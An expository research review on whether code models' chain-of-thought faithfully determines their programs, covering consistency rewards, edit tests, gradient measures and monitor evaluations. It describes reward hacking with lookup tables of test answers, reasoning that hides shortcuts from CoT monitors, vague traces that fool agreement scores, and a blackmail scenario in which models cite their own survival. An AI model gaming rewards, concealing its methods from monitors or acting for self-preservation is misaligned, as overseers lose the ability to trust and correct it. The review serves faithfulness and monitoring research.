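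Recognizing a familiar problem can also be a good start if the model then checks whether the usual method fits. Suppose the trace for the clock problem adds that hours wrap round at midnight, so the last hour must be compared with the first, and the program makes that comparison. The standard solution for ordinary numbers can't explain this agreement, so it is stronger evidence than agreement on sorting alone. It is still limited, because the model may also have learned a standard solution for clocks, or may have chosen the program before it wrote the explanation.

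## Agreement that training has rewarded

In the cases so far, reasoning and code matched as a by-product of how the model wrote them, but developers can also train a model to make them match. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score includes a bonus for agreement, known as a consistency reward, the model will tend to learn to write reasoning and code that agree. A high agreement score afterwards is good evidence that the training worked, but it reveals little about how the model chose its program.

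When training rewards agreement, Goodhart's law applies, which says that a measure becomes a poor guide once people have a reason to push it up. Suppose training raises the match rates in the earlier illustration from 95% for faithful traces and 87% for unfaithful ones to 99% for both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so neither a match nor a mismatch helps a reader tell whether a trace is faithful.

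Rewarding a model when its reasoning matches its code might make the reasoning more faithful, but the matches could not show whether it had. If the training raised the share of faithful traces from 50% to 70%, a reader who knew this could trust each trace a little more. But the model would have produced just as many matches if the share had stayed at 50%.

### Three ways to earn the bonus

The simplest version of the reward adds the bonus to the test result:

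$$R = T + \lambda A.$$

T is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, A is the agreement score, and λ sets how much agreement counts. Suppose a model often plans to write a program that compares every pair of numbers, but writes one that sorts the numbers instead. The program passes, so T is 1, but A is low.

The model could get more reward by starting to follow its plans, so that a plan to compare every pair leads to a program that does so. A developer would hope for this change, which would make the reasoning necessary. Or the model could keep choosing to sort and learn to describe a sort. The trace would then be accurate but have no influence on the program. Both changes bring A to 1 and leave T at 1, so the reward is the same.

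The formula does not determine which change training will produce, but T probably affects it. If a model already picks good programs straight from the prompt, following a worse plan could lose it the test reward, whereas rewording the plan carries no such risk. If it can't solve the task without a written plan, following the plan raises both T and A. A consistency reward would then help most on hard tasks, where readers already had the best reason to trust the trace. This argument rests on incentives, and nobody seems to have tested it on code.

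The model can also get a higher reward by making fewer, vaguer claims. Suppose a trace makes 10 specific claims and 8 of them are true of the program, for a score of 0.8. A second trace makes only two vague claims, that the program processes the list and that it returns a result. Both are true, so it scores 1.0. If λ is 0.5 and both programs pass, the detailed response gets a reward of 1.4 and the vague one gets 1.5, although the detailed trace contains four times as many true claims.

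The same pressure acts on each claim. If a trace has n claims that are right with average probability a, adding one that is right with probability p changes the expected score to

$$\frac{na + p}{n + 1},$$

which is lower than a whenever p is lower than a. Any claim riskier than the average of the others reduces the expected reward.

Some of this pressure is useful, since the model could also reach 1.0 by dropping only its two false claims. But some of the risky claims give reasons. In the first worked example, deleting the statement that the closest numbers must be neighbours would raise a strict scorer's result from 4/5 to 1, but would also remove the only explanation of why the method works.

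A developer could score reasoning by the number of true claims instead of the fraction that are true, so that eight true claims score higher than two, but the model could then pad its reasoning with trivial truths such as "the function returns a value". Requiring the reasoning to cover everything the program does would rule out vague reasoning. But the model could meet that requirement most reliably by describing the chosen program line by line, whether or not the description influenced the choice.

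### Consistency rewards in practice

Developers reward agreement because training on correct answers alone can leave a model's reasoning inconsistent with its answers. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer questions about images, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the conclusion of each reasoning trace matched the answer. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two conflicted, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. The mismatches suggest that the models had learned to reach some answers without using their written reasoning.

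Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier on GPT-5's labels and added its consistency score to the reward. In one of the larger models, the mismatch rate on a set of visual puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy hardly changed (76.1% to 76.6%). They describe the reasoning as more faithful, but they measured the same property they had rewarded. The mismatch rate would also have fallen if the model still bypassed its reasoning but had learned to end it with the answer it was about to give. In that case, training would have removed the mismatches that revealed the bypassing without stopping it.

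The smallest model's accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but 99.9% of its traces still didn't match its answers, so better agreement can't explain its improvement. The 99.9% includes traces with no clear conclusion.

Other consistency rewards differ in what they compare. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains a model to judge actions on a computer screen, using a weighted sum of accuracy, format and consistency much like the formula above. The consistency term targets a problem seen earlier, in which the model gave reasons in favour of an action and then judged it to be wrong. In *Thyme* (2025), a judge model reads only the answer and the last 500 characters of the reasoning, which are usually a summary, so a suitable summary could earn the reward regardless of the reasoning before it.

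*GRPO-CARE* (2025) comes closer to rewarding sufficiency. A slowly updated reference model estimates how likely the correct answer is given each response's reasoning, and a correct response earns a bonus if its estimate is higher than those of other responses to the same question. This bonus is harder to earn with vague reasoning, but reasoning that simply announces an answer chosen in advance would also make that answer very likely.

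*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explains that a reward model evaluating only the generated text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation. These methods share that limitation. One remedy in the survey is to also give the reward model information from inside the network about what influenced its output.

No one appears to have published an experiment that rewards a code model for agreement between its reasoning and its code, then tests whether the model uses the reasoning. Such an experiment would need a second model, trained without the reward, to show whether the reward made the code depend more on the reasoning.

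### How *ReCode* rewards reasoning

*ReCode* rewards the quality of a code model's reasoning instead of its agreement with the program. It begins by training a reward model. A language model writes reasoning for a programming problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one, for example with a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model learns to score the better version higher by minimising

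$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, t_a) - s(x, t_b)\big),$$

where x is the problem, t_a and t_b are the better and worse reasoning, s is the score, and σ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better reasoning scores well above the worse. The program does not appear in the formula, because the reward model never sees it.

The code model then writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response earns

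$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}(R_{\text{out}} = 1)\, R_{\text{proc}}.$$

A response gets 1 for the correct format, 1 for passing all the tests, and up to 1 for its reasoning, but it gets the reasoning reward only if the program passes. Training makes responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Four invented responses show what this condition, or gate, changes:

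| Program | Reasoning score | Reward with the gate | Reward by simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Passes | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Fails | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Fails | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With the gate, the third response's reward is far below the average, so training discourages it. With simple addition, its reward is only slightly below the average. If all four programs had failed, simple addition would still give the highest reward to the response with the best-sounding reasoning, and the model could keep raising its reward without fixing any of the programs.

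Something like this happened when the researchers tried simple addition. The reasoning score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on programming problems stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and the programs improved. The final model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on tests and format alone and 50.4% before either kind of training. On one benchmark it solved more problems than the model trained on tests and format alone while writing 23.4% fewer tokens, so a shorter response is not in itself a sign that a model is gaming its reward.

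The gate doesn't compare the reasoning with the solution, although the researchers describe it as enforcing consistency between them. A response could earn the full reward with a sound plan to compare every pair, followed by a working program that sorts instead. The reward model is also only modestly accurate at judging reasoning about code. Given 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it ranked the sound one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

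*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict what a given program will return and to write down the values of its variables after each block of code. Software checks these values against a real run. The first mistake cancels the credit for every later block, and the model earns credit for its answer only if all the blocks are right. If a program had three equally weighted blocks and the model made an error in the second, it would get a third of the credit for its reasoning and none for its answer, even if the answer was correct.

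This mechanism rules out vague reasoning, and it raised average accuracy to 82.6%, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method. Qin and colleagues say it can "completely resolve the problem of reward hacking". It stops a model from earning credit for a lucky answer after a faulty trace, but it doesn't ensure that the answer came from the trace, since a model could get both right while working them out separately.

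### A training signal that never reached the words

Developers could also apply consistency training to the network's internal states. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried this on several tasks, including one in which small models explained code. For each piece of code, the model wrote an explanation in prose and a set of structured claims about properties such as running time and memory use, which software could verify. During training, a simple classifier tried to predict the verified values from the network's activations, averaged over the explanation. The full training loss was

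$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}.$$

The first term trains the model to predict the next word of the training text, the second trains it to make correct structured claims, and the third, the consistency loss, is the classifier's error.

The consistency loss raised the coupling between internal states and verified values to 98.6% across 12 kinds of claim, compared with 28.6% without it. However, the prose described unrelated algorithms. Given a program for selection sort, the model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of the examples that the researchers reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

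Training calculates the consistency loss from the network's activations on explanations in the training data, never on explanations the model has written. The loss can therefore make the activations carry the right information without making the model any more likely to write a sentence about sorting than one about sums. Only the next-word loss directly trains the wording, and it rewards imitation of the training explanations.

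Ananthula and Kumarappan raised the weight on the consistency loss, λ_cons, from 1 to 10,000, and the prose stayed the same. The classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data, so there was almost no error for the larger weight to multiply. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made no difference either.

The researchers caution that they deliberately paired the code in the training data with mismatched explanations. The next-word loss was teaching the model to describe the wrong algorithm, so the prose was unfaithful partly by design. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary explanations go wrong, and it doesn't show that consistency training makes them worse. It does show that a model can have a near-perfect consistency score inside the network and still write useless prose.

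An agreement score would have caught this failure, because it compares the prose itself with the code. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using reinforcement learning to reward the words a model writes, and then testing for faithfulness by intervention. The test matters because the model can again earn the reward by describing a program it has already chosen.

### Rewards for the output alone

Training can also change the reasoning when the reward depends only on the output, since the same network writes both. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when such a reward is misspecified, meaning that it favours something other than what the prompt asks for. They trained three open models on each of three tasks:

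- The prompt asked for a correct program, but the model earned the reward only if the program passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.
- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned the reward by exceeding it.
- The prompt asked the model to score two responses that people had liked equally, but the model earned the most by favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.

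After training, the models did what the reward favoured in 59% to 67% of cases on the programming task and at least 93% on the other two. In control models trained with the correct rewards, the rate was at most 15%. A monitor model that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task and caught only 18% of the violations on average. In most of the reasoning, the models discussed the task as the prompt described it, and some of the reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing.

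Comparing the reasoning with the output would have helped on only some of these tasks. When the prompt set a word limit, the reasoning was mainly about staying within it, but outputs could run to three times the limit, so the mismatch would have been obvious. When the models scored two responses, their reasoning often ended with the same scores they then gave, so the comparison would have found no mismatch. But the reward had trained the models to act on which company's model had written each response, and their reasoning rarely mentioned this.

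On the programming task, two models' reasoning shrank in some runs to phrases such as "Output code", which any program would match. In other runs it stayed long and included a draft of the faulty program, so the monitor could find the fault by checking the draft.

The models could have produced these results without intending to hide anything. They were rewarded for their outputs, and nothing in the training favoured reasoning that mentioned how the reward differed from the prompt. These results don't establish how common the problem is in ordinary training. The programming results varied widely between runs, and a reward that excludes fully correct programs is more perverse than a test suite with a few gaps. However, the problem doesn't require a direct contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did worse on two of the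 three models and better on the third.

As a partial remedy, they had another model infer a description of the reward from scored outputs, then added that description to the prompt for half of the attempts in a new training run. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and traces now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On the scoring task, the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models.

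### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Unlike these output rewards, a consistency reward depends directly on the words of the trace. Some developers try to avoid any such reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several models. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid the practice, because it expects that enough pressure on reasoning would make it less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar accidents at Anthropic, but notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on monitoring the reasoning.

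The danger probably depends on what the reward favours. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) ask when developers can safely optimise reasoning. Yan and Hewitt cite the paper as finding that reasoning can become obfuscated when its reward conflicts with the reward for the output.

Suppose a program passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers. If the model loses reward for mentioning this trick in its trace, it gets the most reward by using the trick and not mentioning it. An agreement bonus doesn't create this incentive to hide the trick, because a trace that describes it matches the program. In this respect, rewarding agreement looks safer than penalising bad reasoning. But a trace that leaves out the trick and makes only true claims about the rest of the program would get the same bonus.

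### The case for training consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train for consistency far more than they do. Most training scores each response separately, but many faults appear only when someone compares responses. For example, a model that changes its answer to please each user may sound reasonable every time. They propose a general objective for related prompts x₁ and x₂ with responses y₁ and y₂:

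$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big].$$

The function φ is higher when the two responses fit together. A developer could apply this to reasoning by changing the factor the trace presented as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. If a trace gives the length of the list as the reason for sorting, the second prompt could specify a short list. This is a much stronger test than agreement within one response, because an accurate description of the first program doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on the second prompt.

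Pres and colleagues recognise that a model could satisfy a consistency objective in unhelpful ways, such as becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining the objective with ordinary training. They also accept that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", but argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the tests cover a wider range of prompts. This is a good reason to compare behaviour across prompts, but it gives little support to scores based on a single trace and its program.

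Hase and Potts (2026) apply a similar idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They reward reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed prompt. In one setting, the original prompt contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed prompt leaves it out. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to acknowledge the cue's influence, and Hase and Potts train on the new version.

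In one example, a user asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The model agreed, although it would have answered differently without the suggestion. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, stated that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. As Hase and Potts intended, the training made the influence visible without removing it.

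Training improved the monitor's combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms by about 35 points. On one dataset, it caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. But when the cue counted against an answer, the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57%. For more general changes to the question, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on some datasets this was because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Improvement on cues also didn't carry over to these general changes.

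None of these tasks involved writing code, but a similar reward could address the case where team names changed which Fibonacci algorithm a model chose. The model would earn more for reasoning that let a reader predict the effect of deleting the name. The trace would then be more complete but might still be unnecessary, because a model can correctly report an influence while choosing its program directly from the prompt.

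Reasoning sometimes becomes more informative even when developers reward only correct answers and format. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) trained two small models this way and measured how well a monitor could tell whether hints had influenced their answers. The score often rose early in training, then levelled off or fell. It also depended heavily on the training data. Adding tasks that require following instructions precisely raised the peak score for one model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.54 to 0.63 (1 is perfect). Training the same model only on science questions made its reasoning about code much less informative.

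The improvement did not seem to come from answers relying more on the reasoning. As the scores rose, the models' attention, a measure of which earlier text the network draws on as it writes, shifted towards the prompt, and answers often attended less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". Their other test is more reassuring. When they altered a trace's conclusion, the versions of Qwen3-4B with more informative reasoning were usually more likely to change their answers to match, although the pattern was less reliable in the other model.

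## Tests that show more than agreement does

To find out whether a program depends on the reasoning above it, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what happens to the program. They call a deliberate change like this an intervention. They can also intervene on the prompt or on the network's internal state, but editing the reasoning is the most direct test.

### Swapping the plan

In the running example, the trace calls for sorting the list and comparing neighbours. A researcher could replace it with a different plan that works equally well, then have the model write the program as if the new plan were its own:

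> Any two numbers in the list could be the closest. Compare every pair, keep the pair with the smallest gap, and return it.

A program that follows this plan would use nested loops:

```python
def closest_two(numbers):
    best = (numbers[0], numbers[1])
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < abs(best[0] - best[1]):
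                best = (numbers[i], numbers[j])
    return best
```

For [1, 9, 13, 23], this program and the sorting program both return 9 and 13. The output therefore doesn't show which plan the model used, and the researcher has to look at the code.

If the model writes nested loops, the text of the trace can determine its method. If it still sorts, the choice came from somewhere else, most likely the prompt. It might also sort the list and then compare every pair, which makes the sorting pointless. This mixture suggests that both the new plan and the original prompt affected the program. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026), an experiment that gave models faulty plans for repairing code, lists other possibilities, such as switching to a third method or repairing the plan.

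A single run proves little, because the model might have written nested loops anyway. The researcher should also reword the original plan without changing its method, run both versions many times, and compare the results. If nested loops appear in 4 of 100 runs with the reworded plan and 76 of 100 with the swapped one, the swap raised their frequency by about 72 percentage points.

The swap also has to be complete. If the trace still contains the sentence about neighbours in a sorted list, or a full draft of the sorting program, it contains two conflicting plans. Code that sorts would then be weak evidence that the model ignores its trace, because the code could come from what remains of the original plan.

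### Why a mistake is a worse edit

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the two tests on which most later ones are based in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the first, they cut a trace short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. An unchanged answer suggested that the reasoning was post-hoc.

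Lanham and colleagues used eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first test, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The second test ranked the eight sets in almost the same order. They didn't consider either test conclusive, and intended each to rule out one way that reasoning could be unfaithful.

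The first test can't detect a model that uses reasoning it doesn't need. Adding a mistake to the reasoning comes closer to testing whether the model uses it, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake.

Reasoning models often make such corrections. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata disrupted reasoning traces in seven ways on maths, science and logic tasks (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026). The models generally recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably.

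Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, show how much the final answer can conceal. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step, changed a digit in one step, and let it continue. They then labelled 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did after the altered step | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
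| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an odd extra step that absorbed the error | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer although its working led elsewhere | 13.3% |

The model gave the original answer in about 97% of cases, but in most of those it pointed out the error in the altered step, so it had evidently used that step. A researcher who looked only at the final answers might conclude instead that the model ignores its reasoning.

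Reading a model's continuation doesn't always show whether it ignored an error in its reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the traces of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and had a judge model classify the continuations. The share classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Human annotators agreed much better with each other, but their labels often differed from the judge's.

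A valid alternative plan avoids this problem because it contains no error for the model to correct. Either method gives a working program, and the code shows which one the model used. The model may still have a good reason to prefer sorting, such as speed on long lists, so the prompt should make both methods acceptable.

The results of edit tests also depend on the difficulty of the task. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in traces, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of continuations on school maths problems and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. An edit test on a task as easy as finding the two closest numbers therefore can't show how a model uses its reasoning on a difficult repair.

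### High agreement, little response to edits

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and the response to edits in the same models. In one task, twelve models received a short Python function and an input, wrote a step-by-step trace of the variables' values, and predicted the output. The researchers checked whether each prediction followed from the model's trace. They then changed a value in the trace and checked whether the new prediction followed from the edited trace.

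Qwen3-235B's predictions matched its own traces 74% of the time, the highest rate of the twelve models, but matched the edited traces only 17% of the time, the lowest rate. Llama 3.1 70B had lower agreement, at 60%, but followed the edited traces 47% of the time. Anyone choosing a model by its agreement score would have picked the one that responded least to changes in its trace.

Some of this may be good behaviour, because many of the edits introduced false values, and a model that can work out the output from the function has no reason to accept them. But that can't be the whole explanation. Some edits corrected mistakes in a model's trace, and most models followed these corrections less often than they followed false values. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, and the task was to predict what code does rather than write it.

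### Editing plans and editing reasons

The source of the new text can change the result of an edit test. *Thought Branches* tests this in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage these actions had little effect on average, and so did inserting sentences from other models' traces. The handwritten sentences tended to read as out of place, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled new sentences from the model itself and selected ones with the intended meaning.

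In the running example, a researcher could sample traces until the model proposed comparing every pair, then use that passage as the replacement. Deleting the plan to sort is less reliable, because the model may write it again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* deals with this by resampling until the deleted idea stays out of the trace.

The same method can test whether a stated reason affects what a model does. In the blackmail scenarios, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first, but removing such statements had almost no effect on whether they chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

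Skarich found a similar difference in code repair. He sent 1,844 requests to several models on two tasks, a queue stored on disk and a shortest-path search. Each request included an explanation of the bug, a repair plan or both, and Skarich put a plausible but wrong idea into one or both. When only the explanation was wrong, 21.9% of the queue repairs failed, compared with 54.7% when only the plan was wrong. For the path search, the failure rates were 53.4% and 83.0%. After adjusting for differences in the mix of models and wrong ideas, the gaps were 32 and 29 percentage points.

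This doesn't show that explanations have little influence on their own, because models with a wrong explanation still had a correct plan to follow. The explanations and plans also came from Skarich rather than from the models' own traces. Still, both studies suggest that a trace's plan can affect the outcome more than the reasons around it, and an agreement score can't check those reasons. To test a reason, a researcher could cut the trace off before the model proposes a method, change "speed matters most" to "simplicity matters most", and see whether the model plans something different.

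### Code repair with a shortcut

A code repair experiment by Jia and colleagues shows what an agreement score can and can't detect. They asked Gemma 3 models with 4 or 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs from a collection of competition problems. Each prompt included some of the tests the repaired program had to pass, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for passing the visible tests.

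A model could earn the reward by fixing the program or by writing a lookup table, which returns the expected output for each visible test without solving the problem. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate quickly approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at around 32% on hidden tests. The share of programs that were lookup tables rose during training. After ordinary training, the traces almost never mentioned this reward hacking.

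In one task, the program had to decide whether a small grid of symbols appears inside a larger one. The faulty version read the wrong rows and searched the wrong range of positions. After ordinary training, the model wrote a long, repetitive list of cases that the program didn't handle, then proposed sliding a window across the grid and adding error handling. The program it wrote was a table of the eight visible inputs and their answers:

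```python
def solve(lines):
    if lines == CASE_1:
        return 'Yes'
    if lines == CASE_2:
        return 'No'
    # and so on for the other visible tests
```

An agreement score would catch this case, because nothing in the program slides a window across a grid.

But a vaguer trace could easily avoid a low agreement score. Suppose the model had written only: "The current version fails on several of the examples. The corrected version takes the same input, returns Yes or No, and gives the expected result for every example." All of this is true of the lookup table, so the agreement score would be 1. Yet the trace leaves out the fact a reader most needs to know, that the program has memorised the examples.

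### Measuring dependence without editing the trace

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task, without designing a new edit each time. Their main ones use gradients. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a gradient shows how much a tiny change to those numbers would affect the probability of the program it wrote. If g_t is the size of this effect for token t, the two measures are

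$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t},$$

where P is the prompt, C is the trace, and the sums at the bottom cover the whole text, including the program. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. For example, if the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the program, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec suggest that the program depends mainly on the trace.

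They also used masking, which prevents the part of the network writing the program from looking directly at either the prompt or the trace. With A for the program, the masking measures are

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. KL-Nec is high when hiding the trace greatly changes the probabilities of possible programs, which should mean that the trace was necessary.

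Hiding the prompt doesn't remove all of its influence. The network processed the trace with the prompt in view, so its activations at the trace's tokens can carry information from the prompt that the words don't express. A program could therefore depend heavily on the trace through these activations, even if the text isn't informative to a human reader.

### Training that brings the shortcut into the trace

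Jia and colleagues also changed how the models learned from their rewards. The models wrote responses and earned rewards in the usual way, but the researchers altered the updates to the network in four ways:

- **Update mask:** While calculating the update, the network can't look directly from the program to the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** The network can look at the prompt as usual, but the update can't strengthen the direct connections from program to prompt.
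- **CoT Gradient:** Only the positions of the trace's tokens contribute to the update.
- **FACT:** The researchers disturb the network's representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, and train the model to cope with the disturbance.

Models still wrote lookup tables under all four methods, and hidden pass rates stayed about as low as before. But with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, the table appeared in the trace much more often. CoT Gradient was the most consistent, and a judge model found that its traces revealed the shortcut in nearly all cases where the program used one. The gradient mask left the traces almost as uninformative as ordinary training did. The larger Gemma model showed the same pattern.

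The gradient measures were broadly consistent with these results. The prompt's share of the sensitivity was also lower with the three methods that exposed the table than with ordinary training or the gradient mask.

The improvement is narrow. In the published example, the traces that revealed the shortcut did so because they included a draft of the table, while the prose around it still discussed empty inputs and invalid formats. Anyone who read the final program would have seen the same table. Such a trace helps a monitor that reads only the reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the model chose a table instead of repairing the code.

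Arithmetic problems in which the prompt suggested an answer provide stronger evidence that training changed how the models used their traces. The researchers altered the suggested number in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the model's answer. With ordinary training, the number in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. After training with CoT Gradient or either mask, the number in the trace had about as much effect as the one in the prompt, or more. Because this test edits the trace, it provides evidence that an agreement score could not.

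### Measures that mislead

Jia and colleagues tested their measures by comparing two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, according to judge models. The gradient measures correctly rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec gave the opposite ranking, although it is meant to measure necessity. This is a weak test even for the measures that passed, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time.

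KL-DE was unreliable when a model's output was almost certain, as it often is after reinforcement learning. Suppose the probability that a model writes `sorted` as its next token is nearly 100%. The divergence is about 4.6 if masking lowers that probability to 1%, and about 9.2 if masking lowers it to 0.01%. The score doubles, although the model would almost never write `sorted` in either case. Gradient measures were more stable, but they only measure the effect of tiny changes to a token's representation, which may not predict the effect of replacing the whole plan.

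Edit tests have a different problem, because editing a trace may change how the model uses it. Kang and colleagues investigated this in GPT-OSS-20B by controlling the model's attention. When they changed a number in one step of an addition, the model followed the change in the next result only 21.1% of the time. When they also forced it to use attention patterns recorded from unedited runs, it followed the change 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited runs, the rate was 14.7%, so the increase wasn't simply a result of fixing the attention.

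The network seems to have detected something wrong with the altered number and relied on it less. If so, the ordinary edit test understated how much the model had depended on its working before the edit. The effect was weaker at most other steps. All the edits were arithmetic errors, so a valid alternative plan might cause less disruption.

There is some evidence that models don't readily recognise edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open reasoning models whether their traces had been altered. Even when warned of possible edits, the models usually did only slightly better than guessing, including when half the trace was missing. But the test measures what models report, and the Brown experiment suggests that a network can respond to an edit without reporting it.

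### Using a plan and having used it

If the model writes nested loops after the swap, it can take its method from the trace, but it may not have done so in the original run. In that run, the prompt and the plan both pointed towards sorting, and the prompt alone might have been enough. The edit shows only whether the model follows the prompt or the plan when they conflict.

Code models can also make good use of plans that another model wrote, as in the earlier experiment with GPT-5-Mini's plans. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan and another write the program. In 27 of 44 pairings, this worked at least as well as the comparable setup in which one model did both. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.05% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 66.86% when GPT-5.6-Sol did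 both jobs. A model that follows a swapped plan may simply be showing this ability to use another model's plan.

This limits how far a successful edit should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model that relied on its original trace would follow the swapped plan 80% of the time, and a model that didn't would follow it only 5% of the time. Seeing the code change would then raise a reader's confidence that the model relied on its original trace from 50% to 94%. But if the second model usually follows any plan it is given, and so would write nested loops 60% of the time, confidence would rise only to 57%. The numbers are invented, but they show why researchers should combine edits with tests that leave the original trace alone.

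### A combined protocol

To learn how far to trust a model's traces, a developer could run four tests on tasks that each have at least two valid solutions and are as difficult as those that matter in practice.

1. **Score the agreement.** Have a judge compare each trace with its program, and investigate the mismatches. This can catch cases like the sliding window that never appeared in the program. The judge should also list important features of the program that the trace omits, such as a lookup table.

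2. **Score traces known to be post-hoc.** Give the same model finished programs, including ones that use methods it rarely chooses, and have it write the reasoning that might have led to them. Score these traces with the same judge. If they score about as high as the model's ordinary traces, disregard the agreement score as evidence of transparency.

3. **Swap the plan.** Replace the method in each trace with a valid alternative, preferably in words sampled from the model itself, and generate several programs. Compare them with programs written after a harmless rewording, and run the swap in both directions, from sorting to comparing every pair and back. Count mixed programs separately.

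4. **Alter the prompt.** Change details that should affect the method, such as the length of the list, and details that shouldn't, such as a team name. If a detail changes the program, check whether the trace mentions it.

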